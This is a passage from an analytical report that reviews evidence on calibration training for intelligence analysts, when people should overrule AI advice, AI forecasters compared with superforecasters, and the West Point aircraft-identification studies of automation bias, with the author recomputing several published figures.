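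The course had participants answer general-knowledge questions, showed them how their confidence compared with their results, and taught two exercises. In the first, an analyst who is 80 per cent sure of an answer imagines two bets with the same prize. One pays if her answer is right, and the other is a spin of a wheel with an 80 per cent chance of winning. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80 per cent sure and should lower her figure. If she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise it. In the second exercise, she assumes that her answer is wrong and thinks of reasons why.

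Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered the analysts' confidence generally and had not improved their ability to judge when they were right. Across the two types of question, the analysts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points before training and by only one afterwards. This average overstates the improvement because it combines two opposite errors. The analysts became much less overconfident about ranges, but even more underconfident about true-or-false statements. The analysts who changed most on one task also did not tend to change most on the other.

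The course may have caused this by focusing on overconfidence. It repeatedly told trainees that most people are too sure of themselves, and it had them imagine why an answer was wrong, an exercise that gives even overly cautious people reasons to doubt their answers.

Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to put the chance nearer to 60 per cent than 90. That would have improved the judgements of the people in his survey but worsened those of the Canadian analysts, whose 90 per cent forecasts came true about 99 per cent of the time according to Mandel and Barnes's formula. The table gives the expected Brier score for each group's 90 per cent judgements, with and without the advice.

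| | Friedman's officials (right 57% of the time) | Canadian analysts (right about 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 90% | 0.354 | 0.018 |
| Change to 60% | 0.246 | 0.162 |

An agency should therefore measure its analysts' errors separately for different kinds of judgement before it trains them. Otherwise the training may make careful analysts doubt their sound judgements so much that they accept a machine's worse ones.

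### Whether training carries over to intelligence work

None of these trials followed trained analysts back to their jobs and scored the reports they wrote. Friedman tested participants with the same kind of survey that his training text described. Kelly and Mandel tested their analysts on city populations, usually within a few days of the course. The Good Judgment Project came closest to analysts' work in subject matter, because the agencies supplied its questions, but its forecasters were volunteers working from home with no managers to satisfy. IARPA also funded games meant to reduce biases in judgement, which Morewedge and colleagues tested in 2015. Players who learn to avoid a bias in a game must still learn to recognise it when reading cables.

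Some evidence suggests that training in one subject can help in another. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, tested an app with 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their accuracy. But intelligence analysts rarely get the clear weekly results that football forecasters do.

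The Canadian division's method shows how an agency could run a proper trial. It could randomly assign half its analysts to a course, keep the numerical probabilities from their internal drafts and have outsiders determine what happened. It would also need each analyst's estimate from before the manager's review, to separate the effect of the training from that of the review.

Such a trial would be slow. The Canadian division produced only about 220 scorable forecasts a year across all its analysts, and chance has a large effect on small samples. A perfectly calibrated analyst who makes 20 forecasts at 90 per cent should expect 18 to come true, but there is about a 13 per cent chance that 16 or fewer will. Her manager could mistake this bad luck for overconfidence and send her on a course to correct it. Agencies could get results sooner by pooling their forecasts, or by also testing analysts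 on factual questions, which can be scored immediately. But Kelly and Mandel's results show that an analyst's errors on one kind of question may not predict her errors on another.

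## Whether analysts who overrule the machine do better than the machine

People who are too sure of their own judgement see little reason to take advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate.

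### How security professionals treated advice

Everyone answered four questions, saw advice on each and answered again. They guessed a person's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on these events was the average forecast from a public tournament. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because averaging people's estimates is a simple algorithm.

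Members of the public moved further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals moved less than 30 per cent of the way from their first answer to the advice, however its source was described. People in earlier research on advice typically moved 30 to 35 per cent. The professionals' fault was therefore discounting advice in general rather than algorithmic advice in particular, and an agency that replaced its software with a human adviser could expect them to resist the adviser too.

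When participants thought the advice came from people, the professionals and the public forecast about equally well. When they thought it came from an algorithm, the public did better, which Logg and colleagues attribute to the professionals' reluctance to use it. But they scored only three forecasts, and the advice was poor on one of them. The table gives the advice's Brier score on the scale used for Friedman's officials, where lower is better.

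| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 cars | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.04 |
| Sanctions over a cyber attack | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 0.77 |
| Britain begins to leave the EU | 54% | Yes, in March 2017 | 0.21 |

The three scores average 0.34, so anyone who adopted all the advice would have done worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent each time. The advice could still have helped people whose own forecasts were worse or erred in the opposite direction. But a professional who thought sanctions were more than 12 per cent likely was right to resist the advice. The experiment is better evidence of how professionals treat advice than of how much accuracy they lose by ignoring it. The two groups also differed in more than expertise. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, while the public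 sample was evenly split.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues separated people's confidence in themselves from their dislike of algorithms. They asked 403 people to choose whose estimate of a US state's airline traffic would decide their bonus. When the alternative was a stranger's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, but only 66 per cent did when the alternative was their own. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but they had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger, which explains the difference. None of them had yet seen the algorithm make a mistake, and seeing mistakes is what put people off in Dietvorst's experiments.

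### When overruling helps

Overruling a machine raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrulings are correct, as in the example of the thousand images. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people received AI advice of the same accuracy on several tasks. More than half of their overrulings were correct on one task but not on another.

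| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people using the AI got four fewer answers right per hundred than the AI did alone. That gap would result if, for example, they overruled it 20 times in a hundred and were right 8 times and wrong 12. On the bird task, they got more right than the AI did alone and more than they did without it.

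A rough calculation suggests that people settled disagreements with the AI better on the birds than on the reviews. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have disagreed with it on about 48 of every 100 reviews and would have had to settle about 60 per cent of those disagreements correctly to score 69. Always following the AI would have settled 69 per cent correctly. On the birds, they would have disagreed with it on about 36 of every 100 photographs and would have had to settle about 86 per cent of those correctly to score 90. Always trusting themselves would have settled only 61 per cent correctly.

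Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves on it. If they are right, an analyst's record on similar questions is a better guide to whether she should overrule a tool than how strongly she feels about the current case.

Numerical estimates are easier to improve because the analyst can move part of the way from the tool's figure to her own. Even if she is less accurate than the tool, averaging the two figures can help, but only if she makes different mistakes. Suppose the tool's counts of vehicles in a depot are typically off by 10 and hers by 15. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two counts will typically be off by √(10² + 15²) / 2, or about 9. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same trees hide vehicles from both, the average will typically be off by about 11, which is worse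 than the tool's count alone.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

The result for hotel reviews was more typical than the result for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks as different as diagnosis and writing, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

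The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Combinations showed losses on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (−0.27) and possible gains on tasks that involved creating something (+0.19, a result that chance could explain). In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, as an analyst does with a decision aid.

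The comparison is slightly biased against human-AI combinations. Luck partly determines which of the two solo scores is higher, so the higher score tends to overstate that performer's ability. This bias would be too small to explain a loss of 0.54, but it could account for part of the average loss of 0.23.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, and found the same pattern.

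| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Only 54 of the newer experiments tested the AI alone, so the last figure relies on a small part of the evidence. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. AI agents did the reviewing, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A model from another company checked 30 more and found no wrong numbers, but two models can make the same mistake. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

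In the newer experiments, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 proposal that when both make the whole decision, the person choosing between their answers has many chances to reject the better one. An intelligence agency could instead have a tool count the vehicles in every image while analysts work out why they are there. However, the researchers did not assign experiments to one arrangement or the other, so something else about those tasks may have caused the improvement.

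Giving a person the last word doesn't always make results worse. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a test in which people managed stock with recommendations from a language model that had been given the output of a standard ordering formula. They scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent better than the 0.484 for the better of two alternatives, in which either the model or people worked from the formula without the other. Unlike most intelligence analysts, stock managers soon see the results of their decisions.

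### AI against expert forecasters

If human-AI combinations do badly where the AI is stronger, it matters whether AI now forecasts world events better than experts do. The usual standard is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) tested language models on 464 questions and found that the best had apparently passed the human crowd but fell well short of superforecasters, a gap that has since nearly closed.

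| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Several AI systems statistically level with the median superforecaster |
| Metaculus team contest, January to April 2026 | AI team 1.25 points behind a team of ten professionals |
| Metaculus Cup, ending 5 September 2026 | AI systems first, second and fifth, people third and fourth |

ForecastBench is a continuing test that scores forecasts from 0 to 100, where an uninformed guess earns 50. Lightning Rod, a company that makes forecasting models, reported in July that the superforecasters' median scored 69.3 and its own model 67.7. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reports a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between superforecasters and the best system, Cassi AI's. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they conclude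 that a difference is real. A higher value does not prove that the two are equal, and the institute calls parity only likely.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from superforecasters who worked largely alone and updated little, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. It also argues that some questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, had more to do with looking up records than judging world affairs. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

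In contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus, people and AI answer the same questions in the same months, so the age of the human forecasts does not affect the comparison. Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of its ten professionals with those of a team of leading AI systems on 99 questions. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero is a tie, with a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 it had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system that spring, and the top system alone scored −4.51 against the professionals' team.

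Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system had won the open Metaculus Cup by September. Luck could have played a large part in a single contest with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes such tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

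All these scores mix geopolitics with subjects such as business, sport and the weather, so none shows how AI compares with experts on geopolitical questions alone. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many forecasters say that AI does well where data are plentiful but struggles with geopolitical judgement where data are scarce. That is the opinion of people whom AI might replace, but a fair test would have to include the kind of question they describe. The British government has not waited for such a test before using AI forecasters, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, an AI forecasting company, has worked for it.

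### Whether people can improve an AI forecast

The contests compare people with machines, so they don't test whether an expert's edits improve an AI forecast. The closest evidence comes from the ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Forecasters see the market price before they answer these questions, so each answer is in effect an edit to an already good forecast.

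Few of these edits helped. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer who analysed the public results up to 11 August, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, scored worse than the price they had seen. None reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, though the superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest. If superforecasters could not reliably improve on a market price, an ordinary analyst should not expect to improve a strong AI forecast by adjusting it. But that correction makes the test demanding, and people who beat the price by a small amount could easily fail it.

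Good Judgment offers a more favourable example. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions, and the AI did about as well as the market. A week before the September 2025 decision, the AI's explanation of its forecast cited market prices as its starting point. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and that in September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent while the market put it in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates. Moving from 92 to 100 per cent improved the Brier score by only 0.0064 and would have worsened it by 0.15 without a cut, so such a change improves the score on average only if the forecaster is right more than 96 times in 100.

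Averaging several forecasts may be safer than having one expert change them. In the Metaculus contest, teams of two to ten AI systems scored around −2 against the professionals, better than the best single system. The results got worse as Metaculus added weaker systems beyond the tenth. An analyst's own forecast might help such an average because she makes different mistakes from the machines, or hurt it because she makes more mistakes. An agency could find out by recording the AI's forecast, the analyst's independent forecast and the edited version, and scoring all three.

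### The case for human judgement

These results come from questions with public evidence and clear answers, and intelligence work often has neither. Defenders of human judgement in intelligence give five main reasons, some of which researchers have tested much more than others.

Unprecedented events are the most familiar reason for overruling the machine. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), which a former CIA officer wrote for the agency's own journal, quotes Zachery Tyson Brown's argument that no amount of data will let anyone forecast novel events in a complex world. The argument applies to people as well, since an analyst has no more past cases to learn from than a machine does. She might reason better from general knowledge, but that needs to be shown. The market questions on ForecastBench are a partial test because they often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above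 the superforecasters' median on them.

AI has done worse on conditional questions, such as how Japan would respond if China blockaded Taiwan, than on ordinary forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap when it tested this about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute thought AI was still behind superforecasters on conditional questions and were preparing a new test. This is the best available evidence for keeping people in charge of questions about policy choices, but we can infer little from it about analysts, whose conditional forecasts Mandel and Barnes did not score. People and AI can also both fail when the world changes quickly. The article lists as a failure that, in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would that year solve one of the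 Millennium Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics.

People could do better than AI against deliberate deception if they are better at noticing that someone wants them to believe a report. Mulligan warns that informants can use language models to invent plausible intelligence, and image generators to support it with false photographs and documents. He also says that even trained people increasingly fail to spot such fakes, which weakens the case for relying on human instinct. The one test he cites favours AI. In a laboratory, a model distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy by watching their faces, though Mulligan expects it to do worse in the field. No one plants evidence to mislead the forecasters on ForecastBench or Metaculus, so the scores there do not show whether people or AI would be harder to fool.

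Human sources provide information that no sensor can collect, such as what a foreign leader intends. Mulligan imagines a country that hides each valuable phone call among ten convincing fakes. Intercepts would then be nearly useless without an informant who knew which calls were real. This is a strong argument for recruiting informants, but it does not show that a person should judge their reports, since an agency can also give those reports to an AI tool. The analyst has an advantage only if she knows something about the informant that the tool does not, such as his old grudge against the minister he is describing. Mulligan offers no experiment that compares assessments with and without human sources.

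The best reason to overrule a machine is knowing something relevant that is missing from its data. Suppose a tool puts the chance that a minister will resign this month at 20 per cent, and an analyst learns from an embassy that he has already written his resignation letter. She should depart from the forecast even if the tool has a better record than she does, because that record comes from cases in which the tool was not missing such a fact. Many experiments exclude this advantage by design. Logg and colleagues, for example, told people choosing between their own judgement and the airline model that both would have the same information. The results therefore do not measure how much people gain from private knowledge.

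If classification rules allow it, the analyst could also give the tool the new fact and see whether its forecast changes, though it may not change enough. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, who found that language models revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently when given new evidence. Newer models may do better.

Accountability is a different kind of reason because it concerns who should answer for mistakes, which forecasting scores can't settle. A government may require a person to approve a strike or a warning even if a machine would be more accurate. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues accepted that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it makes sense to ask whether AI improves on a person working alone, and on average it does. But an analyst can be accountable without overruling the tool, by signing an assessment,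 explaining the evidence behind it and answering for the result.

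## The aircraft-identification experiments with the public and with West Point cadets

Knowing which mistake its people are more likely to make helps an army decide who should have the final say. Two experiments tested this by asking people to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, a simple version of the task that the Vincennes and Patriot crews got wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future leaders. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as similar members of the public, but it is much less clear that their training was the reason.

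### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants learned to recognise an aircraft by three features: the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of each aircraft. They could see enough to work out the answer in the first five rounds. In the last five, the researchers hid one of the three features completely, so participants could not always be sure.

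After each first answer, a "team member" offered advice, and the participant kept or changed the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, they told participants that the team could not reach them, and the first answer stood.

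The human analyst's advice used the same wording as the AI's, so the experiment could show whether people react to the machine or to the advice.

The AI's advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. With only two possible answers, the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss, even when the researchers described it as well tested. Anyone who could identify aircraft better than chance would have scored best by ignoring the advice. Participants did not know this, and those who believed the AI was well tested had good reason to give its advice some weight. The experiments can show how often people accept advice they could have seen was wrong, but not whether people rely on a real tool as much as its accuracy deserves.

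### Knowledge of AI and changed answers

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. In Russia and China they reached only city dwellers. They gave each person a score for AI background, which combined two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and experience with programming and AI products.

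The researchers predicted that people with almost no background would distrust AI, people with a little would trust it too much, and people with the most would rely on it about the right amount. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after advice from an AI.

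| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The estimates rise and fall as predicted in every row, but only modestly. On the combined measure, people at the peak changed five more answers per hundred than people at the lowest point.

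The last figure in the bottom row probably overstates the fall. It appears to describe someone with a perfect combined score of 1, but nobody in the survey scored above 0.9. Horowitz and Kahn's formula adds 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*² to the log-odds of changing an answer, where *x* is the score. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of changing and the chance of not changing. If the chance of changing is 20 per cent at a score of zero, the formula gives 16 per cent at a score of 1 but about 19 per cent at 0.9. By this estimate, the most knowledgeable participants changed their answers about as often as the least knowledgeable.

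Horowitz and Kahn nevertheless interpret the results as slight aversion to AI among beginners and balanced reliance among the well informed. A count of changed answers cannot support that distinction, because someone who changes one answer in five may be correcting mistakes or abandoning correct answers.

Some evidence about accuracy comes from participants who got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right. When they changed an answer to match the AI, the new answer was better about half the time among those with the least AI background and nearly 70 per cent of the time among those with the most. Knowing about AI may therefore have helped them tell good advice from bad. But three-quarters of all participants had a background score below about 0.31, so the figure of nearly 70 per cent is based on few people.

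The curve also doesn't show that people relied on AI more because they overrated their knowledge of it. Testing that would require comparing what people knew about AI with what they thought they knew.

Skill at the task made a difference of similar size. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with perfect practice scores. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence because participants saw their results. The score measures ability just as well, and a person who is good at a task is right to take less advice on it.

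Survey participants followed the human adviser slightly more readily than the AI when the advisers were well tested, but followed the AI more readily when they were still in testing. The survey therefore found no general dislike of machines. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained person.

Participants with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to whether the algorithm was well tested, while more trusting participants followed it substantially more often when it was well tested. If analysts behave the same way, publishing a tool's good test results may mainly persuade those who already trust AI.

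### How often the cadets followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues saw reasons to expect cadets to do either worse or better than the public. Officers who must decide quickly might leave the decision to a machine, and the average officer may know too little about AI to recognise its risks. But West Point teaches every cadet the basics of AI, and cadets have a strong incentive to learn the limits of tools they may use in combat.

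The cadets volunteered from a compulsory international relations course in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The course director invited 529 students, and 45 per cent completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The groups were therefore similar in age and education, but still differed in other ways.

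| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | 2022 | May 2025 |
| Nationality | Nine countries | Students at a US academy |
| Average practice score | 52% | 77% |
| Average AI background score | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Science or engineering education | 36% | 59% |
| Men | 43% | 72% |

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the aircraft itself. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues classed another 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's as rejections of correct advice. They concluded that the cadets had less automation bias than the public but about as much algorithm aversion.

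These percentages are shares of all the trials that Kahn and colleagues counted, including those in which the participant could not have made the error. For example, participants could not follow wrong advice when the advice was right. About half the advice was wrong, so dividing the number of times each error occurred by half the trials gives a better estimate of how often people made that error when it was possible.

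| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials (half of all) | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 | 229 |
| Share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of right-advice trials (half of all) | 90% | 89% |

Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives nearly the same result for wrong advice. After adjusting for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex, the estimated rate is 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap. The gap is about ten percentage points, twice the gap between the shares of all trials. However, the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably.

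### Why the figures for rejected advice mislead

The corrected figure for right advice is implausible, because it would mean that both groups rejected right advice about nine times in ten. The count probably includes people who had the right answer from the start. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as changing an answer to match it. If a cadet answered "friendly", heard the AI say "friendly" and kept her answer, she would count as averse to the algorithm under this definition, even though she agreed with it.

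Kahn and colleagues say they limited the analysis to trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they counted about twice as many trials as that should leave. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in about four of every nine rounds, which makes about 1,560 trials. Random advice should contradict a choice between two answers half the time, however skilled the person is. That leaves about 780 contradictions, but they counted 1,592 trials. The same calculation for the cadets gives 524 trials and 262 contradictions, but they counted 516 trials.

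Experimenters usually score only the disagreements, and doing so here could change the comparison between the groups. The result depends on how often participants' first answers were right. The table shows the result under two assumptions, one that participants did as well in the easier test rounds as in practice, and the other that both groups were right 65 per cent of the time.

| First answers right | Group | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice |
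|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Public | 80% | 35% |
| 77% | Cadets | 51% | 10% |
| 65% | Public | 72% | 28% |
| 65% | Cadets | 68% | 12% |

The cadets were much better than the public at accepting corrections if practice scores are a good guide to accuracy, but the two groups accepted corrections about equally often if they were equally accurate. These estimates are rough because they also assume that exactly half of the advice was right, and a small imbalance would change the cadets' figures substantially. Kahn and colleagues recorded every first answer, so they could replace these assumptions with measured values.

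Under either assumption, the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. Both groups kept wrong answers more readily than they gave up right ones. This fits Kahn and colleagues' broader conclusion that people were more inclined to ignore the AI than to obey it, though the margin is smaller than the published counts imply.

### Distrust of machines or reluctance to take advice

The cadets did not listen to the human analyst more than to the AI, so they probably did not ignore the AI because it was a machine. The table gives the share of answers that each group changed after different kinds of advice, as Kahn and colleagues report in their text.

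| Advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| From a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| From a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| From an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Each group changed its answers about equally often whether the advice came from the AI or the human. The cadets received each kind of advice about 1,040 times. Allowing for chance, the true difference for them could be anywhere from about 1.7 percentage points in favour of the human to 2.5 in favour of the AI. The range would be somewhat wider if each cadet's answers resembled one another. This rules out a large preference for human advice but not a small one.

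These rates are about half those in Kahn and colleagues' tables of descriptive statistics in the same paper, where the public changed 23 per cent of answers and the cadets 14 per cent. The lower rates might include only some changes, such as those that made an answer wrong, but the paper defines the measure as any change of answer. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers less often than the public. Only the lower rates are reported separately for AI and human advice, so the evidence that cadets treated the two alike depends on figures that need explaining.

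Taken at face value, the result suggests that the cadets discounted advice in general rather than distrusting machines in particular. Logg's national security professionals also moved no further towards advice when they thought it came from people. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from the cadets' confidence in their own first answers. The cadets had some reason for that confidence, since they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the advice was right half the time.

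Kahn and colleagues asked the public and the cadets whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than people, and subtracted the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. The public scored plus 26.6 and the cadets minus 6.9. The cadets' score may reflect an assumption that humans are superior. Yet the cadets as a group were no more willing to accept a correction from a person than from an algorithm, so their opinion of AI seems to have had little effect on what they did.

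The cadets responded more to the description of the adviser than the public did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of the "justified confidence" that West Point tries to teach, meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had been told, but the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate, so the cadets were trusting a description rather than an observed record. An officer with the same habit could put too much faith in a tool because its manufacturer calls it thoroughly tested.

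*Black Box Warfare* found stronger resistance to AI among people already in the military. According to its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments that used a close replica of an AI system for choosing military targets. The experiments showed strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy civilian harm, rather than the automation bias that many people fear. Adding explanations to the system reduced the aversion.

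The strikes in the Israeli task were hypothetical, but the stakes were still much higher than in naming an aircraft. That could explain part of the difference from the cadets, because an officer may reasonably reject some correct recommendations if a wrong strike would kill many civilians. If she would be just as cautious with a human analyst's recommendation, her caution is not algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

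### Whether West Point's training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues argue that their results suggest training makes appropriate use of AI more likely, though they say they cannot definitively prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) went further, reporting that West Point's efforts "seemed to work" and that cadets were less likely to trust a mistaken chatbot. The AI's advice in the experiment was a short statement about one aircraft, and no chatbot was involved.

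The researchers did not randomly assign people to West Point or to its AI courses. Cadets chose a military career and won admission to the academy, so they may have differed from other students before their first class. Many of the 702 people in the comparison group lived outside the United States, and the whole group answered the survey in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap does not matter, because the aircraft task had not changed and the average person still knew little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' greater AI background to the spread of AI tools since 2022. If experience with those tools made people more careful, ordinary students might have improved over the same three years without any military training.

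The data give little support to the idea that knowledge of AI, the most direct link between West Point's courses and the cadets' behaviour, protected people from following wrong advice. In Kahn and colleagues' model, which controlled for whether a person was a cadet, people with higher AI background scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. However, the model used only 870 trials, which may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

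The curve from the first experiment doesn't explain the cadets' result either. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets start further along it, towards accurate reliance. But by Horowitz and Kahn's formula, reliance on AI peaks at a background score of about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average of 0.41. The formula predicts that people with that score will change 25 per cent of their answers, against 24 per cent for people with the young public's average of 0.25. The cadets should therefore have relied on AI about as much as the public, and they relied on it far less. (The comparison is approximate, because the two papers calculate the score slightly differently.)

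The cadets' skill at recognising aircraft is a better rival explanation. The public's average practice score of 52 per cent was barely above guessing. A person who has just learned that she is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to that of an AI described as well tested, while a cadet who has got four rounds out of five right has much more reason to do so. Some of the cadets' apparent resistance to automation bias could therefore be competence at the task, or closer attention to it.

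The cadets still do better after Kahn and colleagues' model adjusts for the practice score, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. Someone who guesses every time has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four right, and someone with a true accuracy of 77 per cent has about a one-in-three chance of getting three or fewer. Adjusting for such a score removes only part of any difference in skill, and the rest may appear in the model as an effect of being a cadet.

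If skill at identifying aircraft explains the result, teaching intelligence analysts to recognise ships or missile launchers might protect them from AI's mistakes more than teaching them how AI works. A trial could test this by randomly assigning cadets to either a course on AI or extra practice with aircraft, then giving both groups the same test. Comparing the cadets with American students surveyed in the same month would be cheaper and would remove the differences in nationality and date, but not the difference in who chooses to attend West Point.

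Horowitz, who worked on both experiments, made a more cautious claim than the one in the headline. He told Defense One that the study suggests training against automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with other groups, including sergeants and mid- and late-career officers, who may have different habits.

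The experiment also leaves out errors that matter a great deal in intelligence work. Like other experiments that score disagreements with a tool, it could not measure omission errors. Kahn and colleagues also excluded the harder rounds from their error counts, because a feature of the aircraft was hidden and nobody could reliably check the AI's answer. An analyst looking at a half-covered vehicle in a satellite photograph usually can't reliably check the AI's answer either. The cadets' good record comes from rounds in which they could see that the AI was wrong by looking carefully at the aircraft.

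## Training against over-trust, and whether it makes people reject good advice

The West Point results can't establish that training protects people from a machine's mistakes. Other researchers have run controlled trials of specific remedies, such as letting trainees see the machine fail or having them judge a case before they see its answer. Several remedies reduced how often people accepted incorrect advice. Most trials did not count how often people rejected correct advice, so some remedies may have looked better than they were. The participants were students, doctors, pilots and members of the public, not intelligence analysts.

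### Letting trainees see the machine fail

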